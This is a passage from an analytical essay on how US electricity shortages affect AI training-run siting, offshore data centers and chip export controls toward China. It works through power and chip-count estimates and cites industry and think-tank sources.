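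A training run can pause to cut power use if its operators regularly save a copy of the model, but thousands of expensive chips then sit idle, and pausing a finished model interrupts service to its customers. As Ostrovsky concedes, data centers would already be cutting their power use this way if it were easy. Temporary cuts also don't help where a power line or substation is full for most of the year.

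The third argument is that much of the announced demand will not materialize. EPRI treats announced capacity as an early indicator and advises against reading it as a forecast of peak demand, because data centers take years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated maximum. A utility that adds up every request will overestimate the shortage, because some of those requests are for projects that nobody will build.

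Epoch's case is convincing about price but weaker about time. A company can pay more to get a turbine sooner, but high prices don't produce many more turbines by next year, so other companies wait longer. Morgan Stanley estimates a gap of 33 GW even after allowing for on-site generation. Data centers are also likely to generate only a limited amount of power themselves. The insurance broker Howden calculates that they would need about 110 GW from outside the grid by 2030 to keep their share of US grid capacity at its 2025 level of 5 percent. Howden considers that much unlikely, and RAND expects 49 GW.

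### What a single training run needs

None of these totals is the power needed to train one model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The disclosure accompanied the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

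Suppose a company wants to finish a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, and training might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. The number of chips is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 32,000

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, puts the peak power demand of xAI's Memphis data center at about 150 megawatts (MW) when it had 100,000 H100s. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead, so 32,000 chips need about 48 MW. If the chips achieved only 20 percent of their peak speed, the run would need more chips but still less than 100 MW. Under the original assumptions, xAI's Grok 3, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, would have needed 116 days on 100,000 chips. That is plausible, because EPRI says that large runs now last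 more than 100 days.

A 48 MW site is small by current standards. American companies could fit hundreds of training runs of that size within the tens of gigawatts that data centers already use.

Anthropic's figure may not be typical, though. The company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure also applies only to most Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in its first stage of training. That would require roughly 0.7 GW for 90 days with H100s, and less power with newer chips.

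The final training run also accounts for only a small part of a developer's computing. Ostrovsky reports that it took less than a quarter of the spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, with the rest going to experiments and unreleased models. Developers also need computing for inference, which means running models for customers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split about equally among training, experiments and inference. Experiments and inference use a lot of electricity, but a company can divide them among many ordinary sites. A power shortage is therefore likely to limit how many experiments American companies run and how many users they serve long before it stops them from training a model.

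### How large one site can get

The largest runs could still outgrow the places that host them. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast their power from three trends. Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year, which raises the power needed. Chips do more per watt each year, and runs last longer, both of which lower it. With middle values of 40 percent a year for efficiency and 15 percent for duration, power grows by:

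4.2 ÷ (1.40 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

EPRI and Epoch AI expected the largest training run to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. In January 2025, RAND had forecast that one run could need up to 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

Construction is roughly keeping up with RAND's forecast. The record for the power of computing equipment in a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In April 2026, Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. The first phase of a new Meta data center should add 1.7 GW by early 2028. If the record is 1.7 GW then and keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach 8 GW by the end of 2029.

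RAND's figure for 2028 therefore seems likely to be right. The figure for 2030 requires two more doublings and a site that draws more than the roughly 7 GW the country's largest power plant can generate.

It is less clear than it was in 2025 that anyone will need 8 GW to train one model. If the largest training run had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok 3, it would have passed 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a fiftieth of that. They don't disprove the trend, which covers only the largest runs, but a company can evidently stay near the frontier with much less power than the forecasts assumed.

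### Splitting a run between sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Usually each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated for the model weights, average them, and all apply the result, so the copies are identical when the next step starts.

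Exchanging results between sites is the expensive part of splitting a training run across them. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored as two bytes each, the sites have to send about two terabytes after every step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries ten terabits a second. If the computing takes ten seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle about 14 percent of the time. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds. The main burdens for the company are the price of very fast fiber links and the time lost when a fault at one site holds up all the others.

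It can also let each site take many training steps before the sites compare results. This needs far less fiber, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart between comparisons, so the final model may be worse or need more training to reach the same quality.

Developers have already split training runs over short distances. EPRI reports synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined a hypothetical 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need a little over 0.8 GW, half as much as the first phase of Meta's new site. But Sevilla and Troynikov expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before trying this.

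Splitting a training run across several sites makes a local power shortage much less of an obstacle, though it adds no electricity to the national supply. A company with good fiber links between sites can combine spare power from Texas, Louisiana and Ohio before it needs any from abroad. It could also add a site in Canada this way.

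## Does a shortage of power move training abroad?

So far, the shortage of power has mostly moved training to other American states. The United States received a larger share of the world's new AI compute in early 2026 than its average since 2022, even though its utilities were already struggling to connect new sites. That could change, because a company that can't get power in Texas has a reason to build in Abu Dhabi if its chips will run sooner there and it can accept the local law and the risks. Three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have estimated how close other countries are to offering those conditions.

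### One data center in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares what the same AI data center would be worth to a hyperscaler in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The hypothetical site draws 100 MW and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. For each country, the paper estimates what the company would pay for construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, when the site would open, and what it would earn over twelve years. The paper then adds a value for the business at the end of that period, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings, and discounts everything to today's money at 6 percent a year. The resulting life cycle value is about $10 billion in the United States.

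Computing equipment costs about the same in every country and accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the upfront spending, so cheap land or labor makes little difference. The researchers assume revenue is the same too, with a GB200 initially renting for $10 an hour in all ten countries and in use 70 percent of the time.

Time to power varies much more. The estimate for each country is the average of two cases, one where the company waits for the grid and one where it runs gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection is ready. For the United States, these take 30 and 18 months, an average of 24. The UAE is slightly faster at about 22 months. Most of the other countries take two to three years, but South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42.

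The UAE ranks first, with a life cycle value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, which is second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also change one input at a time to find out what matters most to the American site:

| Change | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
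| Site opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Site opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Site opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Site opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

### Why speed matters more than the price of power

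At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that the researchers assume for the United States, a site that draws its full 100 MW all year pays:

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.075 ≈ $66 million

The same site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. One month's revenue at that rate would pay for three years of electricity. (Revenue falls later, as newer chips make the old ones less valuable.)

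A one-year delay doesn't cost the company a full year's revenue, because the site still runs for twelve years and the company also buys the chips later. What the company loses is a year's return on the investment. At a rate of 6 percent, that comes to:

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

This is close to the $543 million in the table. Jensen Huang's much higher estimate, cited earlier, was for lost revenue at a site ten times as large.

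Doubling the price of electricity adds at most $66 million a year. Over twelve years that is about $790 million, but the company pays most of it years from now and can deduct it from its taxes. By these figures, a month's delay costs about $45 million, roughly what a 10 percent rise in the price of power would cost over the site's life.

A developer racing competitors probably loses more than this from a delay, because discounting future revenue doesn't account for the customers who leave for a better AI model or the experiments the company can't run in the meantime.

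High electricity prices in the United States would give companies only a weak reason to build abroad if they could get power quickly, but a long wait would give them a much stronger one, even if the electricity were cheap.

### The UAE's lead is small and only partly about speed

Speed explains less than half of the UAE's lead in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' results, although they attribute its first place largely to speed. The UAE is two months faster, which is worth about $90 million to $120 million, or roughly 1 percent of the site's value, but it leads by 3.5 percent. The rest must come from other inputs that differ between the countries, such as taxes and construction costs. American projects would have to save about six months to catch up, rather than the two or three that would be enough if speed were the main difference.

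The lead is also smaller than the likely error in the revenue assumption. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the life cycle value by about 8.5 percent. The researchers checked what Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips and found that prices in most of the ten countries were within a 10 percent band, while South Korea's were 23 percent higher. A price difference well inside that band could therefore reverse the order of the UAE and the United States.

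The listed inputs omit the wait for a US export license, which a company needs to ship the chips to the UAE but not to Texas. If licensing delayed the opening by two months, the UAE would no longer be faster. The US government can therefore influence where companies build by how quickly it processes applications.

### What war does to the Gulf's advantage

The ranking also leaves out the war with Iran that began in February 2026, which brought attacks on data centers in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model the war's effects separately, in two scenarios for the UAE.

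In the short-war scenario, construction takes six months longer, disrupted shipping makes everything except the computing equipment 10 percent more expensive to build, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the upfront investment each year. The UAE goes from 3.5 percent ahead to 1.7 percent behind. In the prolonged-war scenario, the delay is a year, the same construction costs rise by 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent a year. The UAE then drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

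An 18-month delay alone would only push the UAE down to fourth. The extra costs in the prolonged war must therefore lower its rank more than another six months of delay would, so speed matters less in a war zone than elsewhere.

The insurance assumptions may be too low. The researchers cite one estimate that $100 million of war coverage in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. That 5 percent rate is five times the one in the prolonged war scenario. An owner might insure only part of a site, and prices may have fallen since, but a company that had to insure all its chips at 5 percent would find the UAE much less attractive than either scenario implies.

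In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page said that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centers worldwide, but could slow it and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI. The disruption in funding could also affect American sites if Gulf investors help to pay for them.

### How far to trust the ranking

The estimates of time to power rest partly on judgment. For the United States, the researchers started with 23 large projects in an Epoch AI database and could use 20 of them. Those with their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers added five months to each figure because queues had grown and the database probably favored fast projects. This raised the American average from 19 months to 24, compared with 22 for the UAE. The researchers had good reasons to be cautious,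 and they treated other countries' announced dates skeptically too, but without the adjustment the United States would be three months faster than the UAE instead of two months slower.

Less data is available for the other countries. The estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India relies mainly on two projects by one company, Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States.

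The time estimates also exclude the early search for land and permits, and assume that the company builds in a favorable part of the country, such as Texas. They therefore probably understate how long building in the United States now takes, since local voters often stop a project before it has its permits. Gulf governments can override such opposition.

The size of the site also matters. A 100 MW site could handle the training run of 10²⁶ operations described in the previous section, but the researchers note that it is no longer large enough for training at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company can fairly easily generate 100 MW on site, behind the meter, but generating a gigawatt or more this way is much harder. American projects owe much of their speed to behind-the-meter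 power, and the researchers write that without it, American waits would look more like Germany's.

For the largest sites, the UAE's advantage may be greater than the ranking suggests, because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. But two large American sites have come online well ahead of the UAE's average. OpenAI had 147 MW running in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months, and a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months.

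### Where the chips have gone

If a lack of power were driving AI out of the United States, the American share of AI compute should be falling. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of AI compute in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. (Synergy's figure of 54 percent, cited earlier, covers computing capacity in general.) In October 2026, Epoch published a different kind of estimate, based on customs records and China's chip production. It estimated that the United States had received 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 and China about 10 percent.

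The American share of the world's AI computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch estimate reported in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on clusters in place and the other on shipment data, which can miss chips that are later moved to another country. But the rise from 72 to 78 percent comes from a single method, and premise 3 implies a fall.

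The current share doesn't refute the premise, though, because chips arrive late in a project. A data center that opened in early 2026 was probably approved about two years earlier, when fewer American sites were waiting for power and far fewer voters were angry about data centers. The share therefore reflects conditions in 2024 better than today's.

A rising American share can also hide rapid growth abroad. Suppose that the share going to countries other than the United States and China fell from 18 to 12 percent in one year. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. The amount going to those countries would still increase by about 70 percent:

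2.5 × (12 ÷ 18) ≈ 1.7

For the chip controls, this growth matters more than the share.

### Announced sites and running ones

The customs estimate also gives a rough ceiling for what is running in the countries that compete for AI data centers. If the United States has received 72 percent and China 10 percent, everyone else has 18 percent. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 GW, by Epoch's earlier estimate. If power use follows computing capacity, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Norway and every other country outside the United States and China had between them chips that would draw:

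0.18 × 30 GW ≈ 5.4 GW

Some plans are very large compared with that total. The three gigawatts that Dylan Patel estimates for Malaysia would make up more than half of it if AI chips had filled all that capacity by the end of 2025. They almost certainly had not, so much of the capacity was probably unfinished or held ordinary servers. OpenAI's planned one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi would alone add almost a fifth to the total.

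Europe has even less AI computing power in operation than its plans suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of its major publicly reported AI data centers together, including Norway's, appear to contain less computing power than the one in New Carlisle. The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but no construction had begun a year later. If the gigafactories used as much power per chip as the Abilene site, which needed more than 200 MW for 100,000 GB200s, all five together would need a little over one gigawatt.

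France and Australia have plans for gigawatt-scale sites, but even if these open on time, they will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. As of mid-2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. India has some large data centers, but Colt opened its 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

The largest AI data centers are mostly in the United States. Liang (2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large sites worldwide, operating or under construction, and that only three were in China. According to Epoch AI, the largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

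The list is a good guide to where companies can train the largest AI models. Its sites account for only about 27 percent of the world's AI compute, though, and many smaller foreign data centers could be missing, so it is a poor measure of offshore compute in general.

### Power, money, customers and law

A data center abroad supports premise 3 only if its owner would have built it in the United States had there been enough power. Many foreign projects don't meet this condition because their backers want them in a particular country.

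The European gigafactories are an example, because the European Union wants computing capacity on its own territory, and more power in Ohio wouldn't change that. Money and politics also explain a French-Emirati joint venture worth more than $30 billion and backed by MGX, an Emirati investment fund. France does use power to attract builders, with four sites near power stations where a data center can connect almost at once. But that probably affects the choice between France and Germany more than the choice between France and Texas.

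Many countries also have privacy and data laws that require some work to stay within their borders, and some customers prefer a nearby data center. Cloud companies have built sites around the world for two decades for these reasons, and they would keep doing so even if American electricity were abundant.

In Malaysia, much of the demand comes from Chinese companies renting chips they have trouble buying at home. The chip controls created that demand, and a shortage of power in Virginia has little to do with it.

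India is harder to classify. Its government offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide. This could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100 MW site, about as much as opening a year sooner. A company that takes the offer may be moving for the tax break, but a power shortage at home would make it more willing to move.

Power is a more plausible motive for building in the Gulf than anywhere else. Governments there offer energy, fast approvals and capital together, so it is hard to tell which one attracted a given project. The region is also well placed to serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. An American company might build in Abu Dhabi because the Emirati partner is paying, because it wants those customers, or because it can't get a gigawatt at home by the date it needs.

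In the clearest case of grid delays moving projects across a border, some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because of the long wait for a German connection. The United States is much larger and has fifty states with different rules, so American developers can usually avoid a slow utility without leaving the country. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies of that size have the resources to search every state before looking abroad.

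They are still running into limits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power the company's biggest issue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States can't build all the computing capacity the world will need, and that it should share the work with allies because of power, politics and customers' demand for local compute. Part of their case for building abroad would still hold if every American site got its electricity on time.

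### Training or serving customers

Local customers and data laws give companies reason to run finished AI models abroad, but rarely to train them there, since users don't care where a model was trained. Copyright law can even discourage training in some countries. A company moving its training abroad for lack of power would look for a large site that opens quickly, whether or not it had customers nearby.

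A site's purpose can change, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a new data center starts with training, while its chips are the newest available, and later shifts to serving users. The same chips in Abu Dhabi might train an AI model in 2027 and serve users in Europe in 2029. An announcement that a site is for training or for serving users is therefore weak evidence of what it will do over its lifetime.

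A shortage of power in the United States may well move inference abroad before training. Suppose an American company uses a third of its power for inference, in line with Epoch's estimate for 2025, and another third for training. If it moves half of its inference to data centers abroad, near its customers there, it frees a sixth of its power at home, enough to expand training by half. Training stays in the United States, but the number of chips abroad still rises, and the company has to copy its model weights to the foreign sites to serve customers from them.

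Moving inference abroad is only somewhat better for the chip controls than moving training. A Chinese company can rent or buy chips installed for inference and train on them, although one small site would give it less computing power than a large training cluster.

Premise 3 is therefore wrong about training up to 2026, but reasonable as a warning about offshore compute in the next few years. Longer waits in the United States would add to the capacity that companies already build abroad for other reasons, and by the Carnegie estimates one more year of waiting would put four countries ahead. A large project that American voters blocked in November 2026 might have opened in late 2028, so until about then it will be hard to tell from chip shipments whether its developer went to another state or another country.

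## What denying chips achieves when electricity is scarce

An American power shortage hardly changes what the United States gains by denying chips to China, because China has plenty of electricity and too few chips to use it on. The shortage matters more for exports to other countries, because it weakens one argument for keeping chips at home, which is that American companies need all of them. In 2026, some of those companies had chips they didn't have the electricity to run.

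### China has the power but not the chips

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. All the world's data centers used 788 TWh that year, according to Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is about 7 percent of what China generated.

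China also plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, more than the entire US has today. Two-thirds of it should be renewable, so its average output will be much lower than 1,500 GW. But China already has some spare generating capacity. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) found that China's low-carbon generation grew faster than its demand in 2025, and its fossil fuel plants generated 56 TWh less than the year before.

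Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also estimates 4 percent for 2026, even though it assumes that Huawei will make two million chips.

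Huawei is only part of Chinese production. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese makers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and Epoch attributes about 800,000 to Huawei. If the other makers' chips are as good as Huawei's, Chinese output might be 8 percent of Nvidia's. (Google and Amazon design their own chips too, so Nvidia's output also understates the American side.)

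Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing processors, and building more power stations would not solve either problem. Denying China finished chips works as well as it does because these separate controls on memory and machinery stop China from making enough of its own.

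China can still build large sites with the chips it has. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips that started running in Zhengzhou over the summer. That equals 6 percent of the number of chips Chinese makers delivered in 2025.

### One training run on two kinds of chip

*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) compares two systems from 2025. Nvidia's links 72 GB200 chips, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16 bits, and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's links 384 Ascend 910C chips, performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and draws 559 kilowatts. Huawei's system is faster only because it has more than five times as many chips.

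Suppose a company wants to do the training run from earlier, 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and its chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. It needs a combined peak speed of:

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

| | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Systems needed | 178 | 107 |
| Chips needed | 12,800 | 41,000 |
| Power, before cooling the building | 26 MW | 60 MW |
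| Electricity over 90 days | 56 GWh | 129 GWh |
| Share of the maker's 2026 chip output | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The Chinese run uses an extra 73 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $5.5 million at the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier for the United States. China generates that much in under four minutes. The 41,000 chips would cost around $800 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for a newer Huawei chip.

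The chip shortage is much worse for frontier training runs. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next very large model, would take more than 600,000 of the Huawei chips, or about 40 percent of Huawei's 2026 chip output. The same run would take about 3 percent of Nvidia's output. Using Huawei's chips would also require half a gigawatt more power than using Nvidia's, a serious problem in Virginia but a small one in China, which plans to add about 300 GW of capacity a year.

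The example probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips may spend more time waiting for data. Epoch reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia chips. If the Huawei chips achieved only 20 percent of their peak speed, the smaller run would need 82,000 of them and 120 MW.

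Electricity can't make up for this, because a chip already running at full speed does no more work when its owner has power to spare. A company with too few chips can train for longer, but then its model comes out later. What spare power does let China do is run every chip it gets, however inefficient. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips drew as much as the 910C, and cooling and losses added 40 percent, they would need:

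1.5 million × 1.46 kW × 1.4 ≈ 3.1 GW

Over a year that is 27 TWh, about half of the fall in Chinese fossil fuel generation in 2025. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) also did not think higher power use would hold China back, based on the design of Huawei's system, which connects chips across 16 cabinets with optical links. They estimated that it used 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's, slightly more than the 2.3 in the figures above.

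A leak of Nvidia chips matters far more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. At 1.5 kW each, that would be about a million H100s, more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

### Who gains most from an efficient chip

A company that is short of power cares most about how much work a chip does per watt. Suppose an American company has a 100 MW site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, and can't get a larger grid connection. Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt. If that's right, replacing the chips would give the company as much extra computing power as finding another 440 MW for Blackwells. (Chipmakers tend to quote favorable workloads, so the real gain may be smaller.)

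A Chinese company with spare power cares about work per chip, so it would keep its old chips running and add new ones beside them. Inefficient chips cost it some extra money for electricity, whereas a company with a fixed power supply would lose more than half its computing power by switching from the GB200 to the 910C. Denial therefore hurts China less than it would hurt a country short of both chips and power, but only because China can use its spare power to make up for lower efficiency, and it still lacks the chips.

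Performance per watt has also improved faster than performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices doubled about every five years and their power consumption about every fifteen. Each new generation therefore helps buyers who are short of power more than those who are short of money.

Since January 2026, BIS has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China under license. An American company with limited electricity has good reason to prefer a newer chip, so it would lose little without the H200. But for a Chinese company, the H200 is better than anything Huawei plans to release before the end of 2027. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about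 4.5 GW of electricity, which China could supply much more easily than the United States.

Chinese demand for the H200 is uncertain. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that by the time President Trump agreed to the sales, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The shortage of Chinese chips makes that plausible, but China may also be willing to fall further behind for a few years to build up Huawei.

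*US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026) gives electricity too much weight. It argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on price, which depends on the supply and cost of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an American AI data center's revenue, and cite an estimate that depreciation of chips and servers costs about seven times as much as electricity each year. A Chinese company using the 910C would have to pay less than 43 percent of the American price for electricity to match the GB200's electricity cost per operation.

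Xie's argument is stronger for inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. China could therefore compete on the price of inference long before it can train models as large as the American ones, though it would still have few chips to run them on.

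### Do exports take chips from American companies?

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) that chip sales to the Gulf would come at the expense of American businesses, because every major AI company was racing to buy every chip it could find. Senate Democrats made the same objection, according to the think tank CEPA. In December 2025, McGuire still thought Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand.

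The argument that exporting a chip deprives American users of computing capacity holds only if an American buyer could have powered the chip. If the buyer lacks the electricity, American users lose nothing from the export during the time the chip would have sat in storage.

Early signs of this appeared in Nvidia's hometown, Santa Clara, California. Fortune (2025) reported that two data centers there stood empty because the local utility could not supply them with power. One was still a shell about six years after the developer applied to build it, and the other was a 48 MW project nearby. Neither building had chips in it, however. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues still described chips stuck in warehouses as a future risk, since owners usually take delivery at the end of construction.

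By October 2026, Amazon had Nvidia servers sitting idle in warehouses, which *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) attributes to power shortages at data centers. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026) reports allegations that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, some of it for sites without electricity.

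At about $40,000 per B300, $5 billion would buy at most 125,000 chips, only 2 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. If each of the five largest American owners of AI compute had $5 billion worth of chips in storage, the total would be about a tenth of that output.

Some chips will probably sit idle. At 3.4 kilowatts each, Nvidia's 2026 chips would draw about 20 gigawatts, two-thirds as much as all AI chips sold through 2025 combined. Each gigawatt of new data center capacity that opens late leaves almost 300,000 of them without power.

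The most recent evidence, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026. A power shortage alone should push rental rates up, because chips already running become more valuable when nobody can switch on new ones. Falling rates suggest weaker demand or a larger supply of chips for rent.

Export controls may have added to the chip surplus. Nanos and colleagues report that after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Some of those chips could now go to American buyers.

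The claim that American companies need every chip was reasonable in 2025 but too strong by late 2026. Exporting a chip now harms American users less than it did, but it still does some harm. Amazon presumably bought its servers for sites it expects to open, so it would still need a chip that waits three months for power. Companies with powered sites also still want the newest generation, for the reasons given above.

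A domestic power shortage weakens only the commercial reason for keeping chips at home. An otherwise idle chip adds to American computing power if an American company uses it at its own site in Norway, but it adds to China's if a Chinese company gets it. China's gain is still a concern even though no American could have used the chip.

### How slow building narrows the American lead

American companies can lose ground to China even if no chips leak there, because chips can't train models without electricity. OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its advantage if the "electron gap" with China persists, according to Yew and Wen. They also cite Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it is adding electricity much faster.

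The American lead is large enough to absorb some delay. By Epoch's customs-based estimate, the United States has received about 7.2 times as much new AI compute since 2022 as China. If new chips kept arriving in that proportion but American companies could power only half of theirs, the ratio for new compute would fall to 3.6 to 1. A general delay of one year would do slightly more damage. New capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if the United States fell a year behind schedule and China did not, the ratio would drop to:

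7.2 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 2.9

Musk's prediction would require many more Chinese chips as well as more power. Epoch calculates that even if China expanded its production of high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Chinese companies could overtake sooner only by getting far more foreign chips or making their own much better than Huawei plans.

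The controls are meant to limit China's ability to design weapons and run surveillance systems, and to preserve American technological leadership. American power shortages don't affect the first aim, because they leave China with the same number of chips, but they can matter as much to the second as a major change in export policy. If the United States gets 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about 16.6 million H100 equivalents, China would have about 2.3 million at the current ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Selling China three million H200s, each roughly equal to an H100 in processing speed, would raise its total to 5.3 million and cut the ratio to 3.1 to 1. A one-year delay in building American data centers would cut it by nearly the same amount.

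## Chinese companies renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies rent large numbers of American AI chips in foreign data centers, and until November 2026 this was mostly legal. Renting is therefore the best-documented example of premise 4, the danger that capacity abroad is harder to keep from rivals. Since November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license for chips in any foreign data center that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a leading model, but BIS depends on data center owners to find out who their customers really are.

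### Who rents, where and how much

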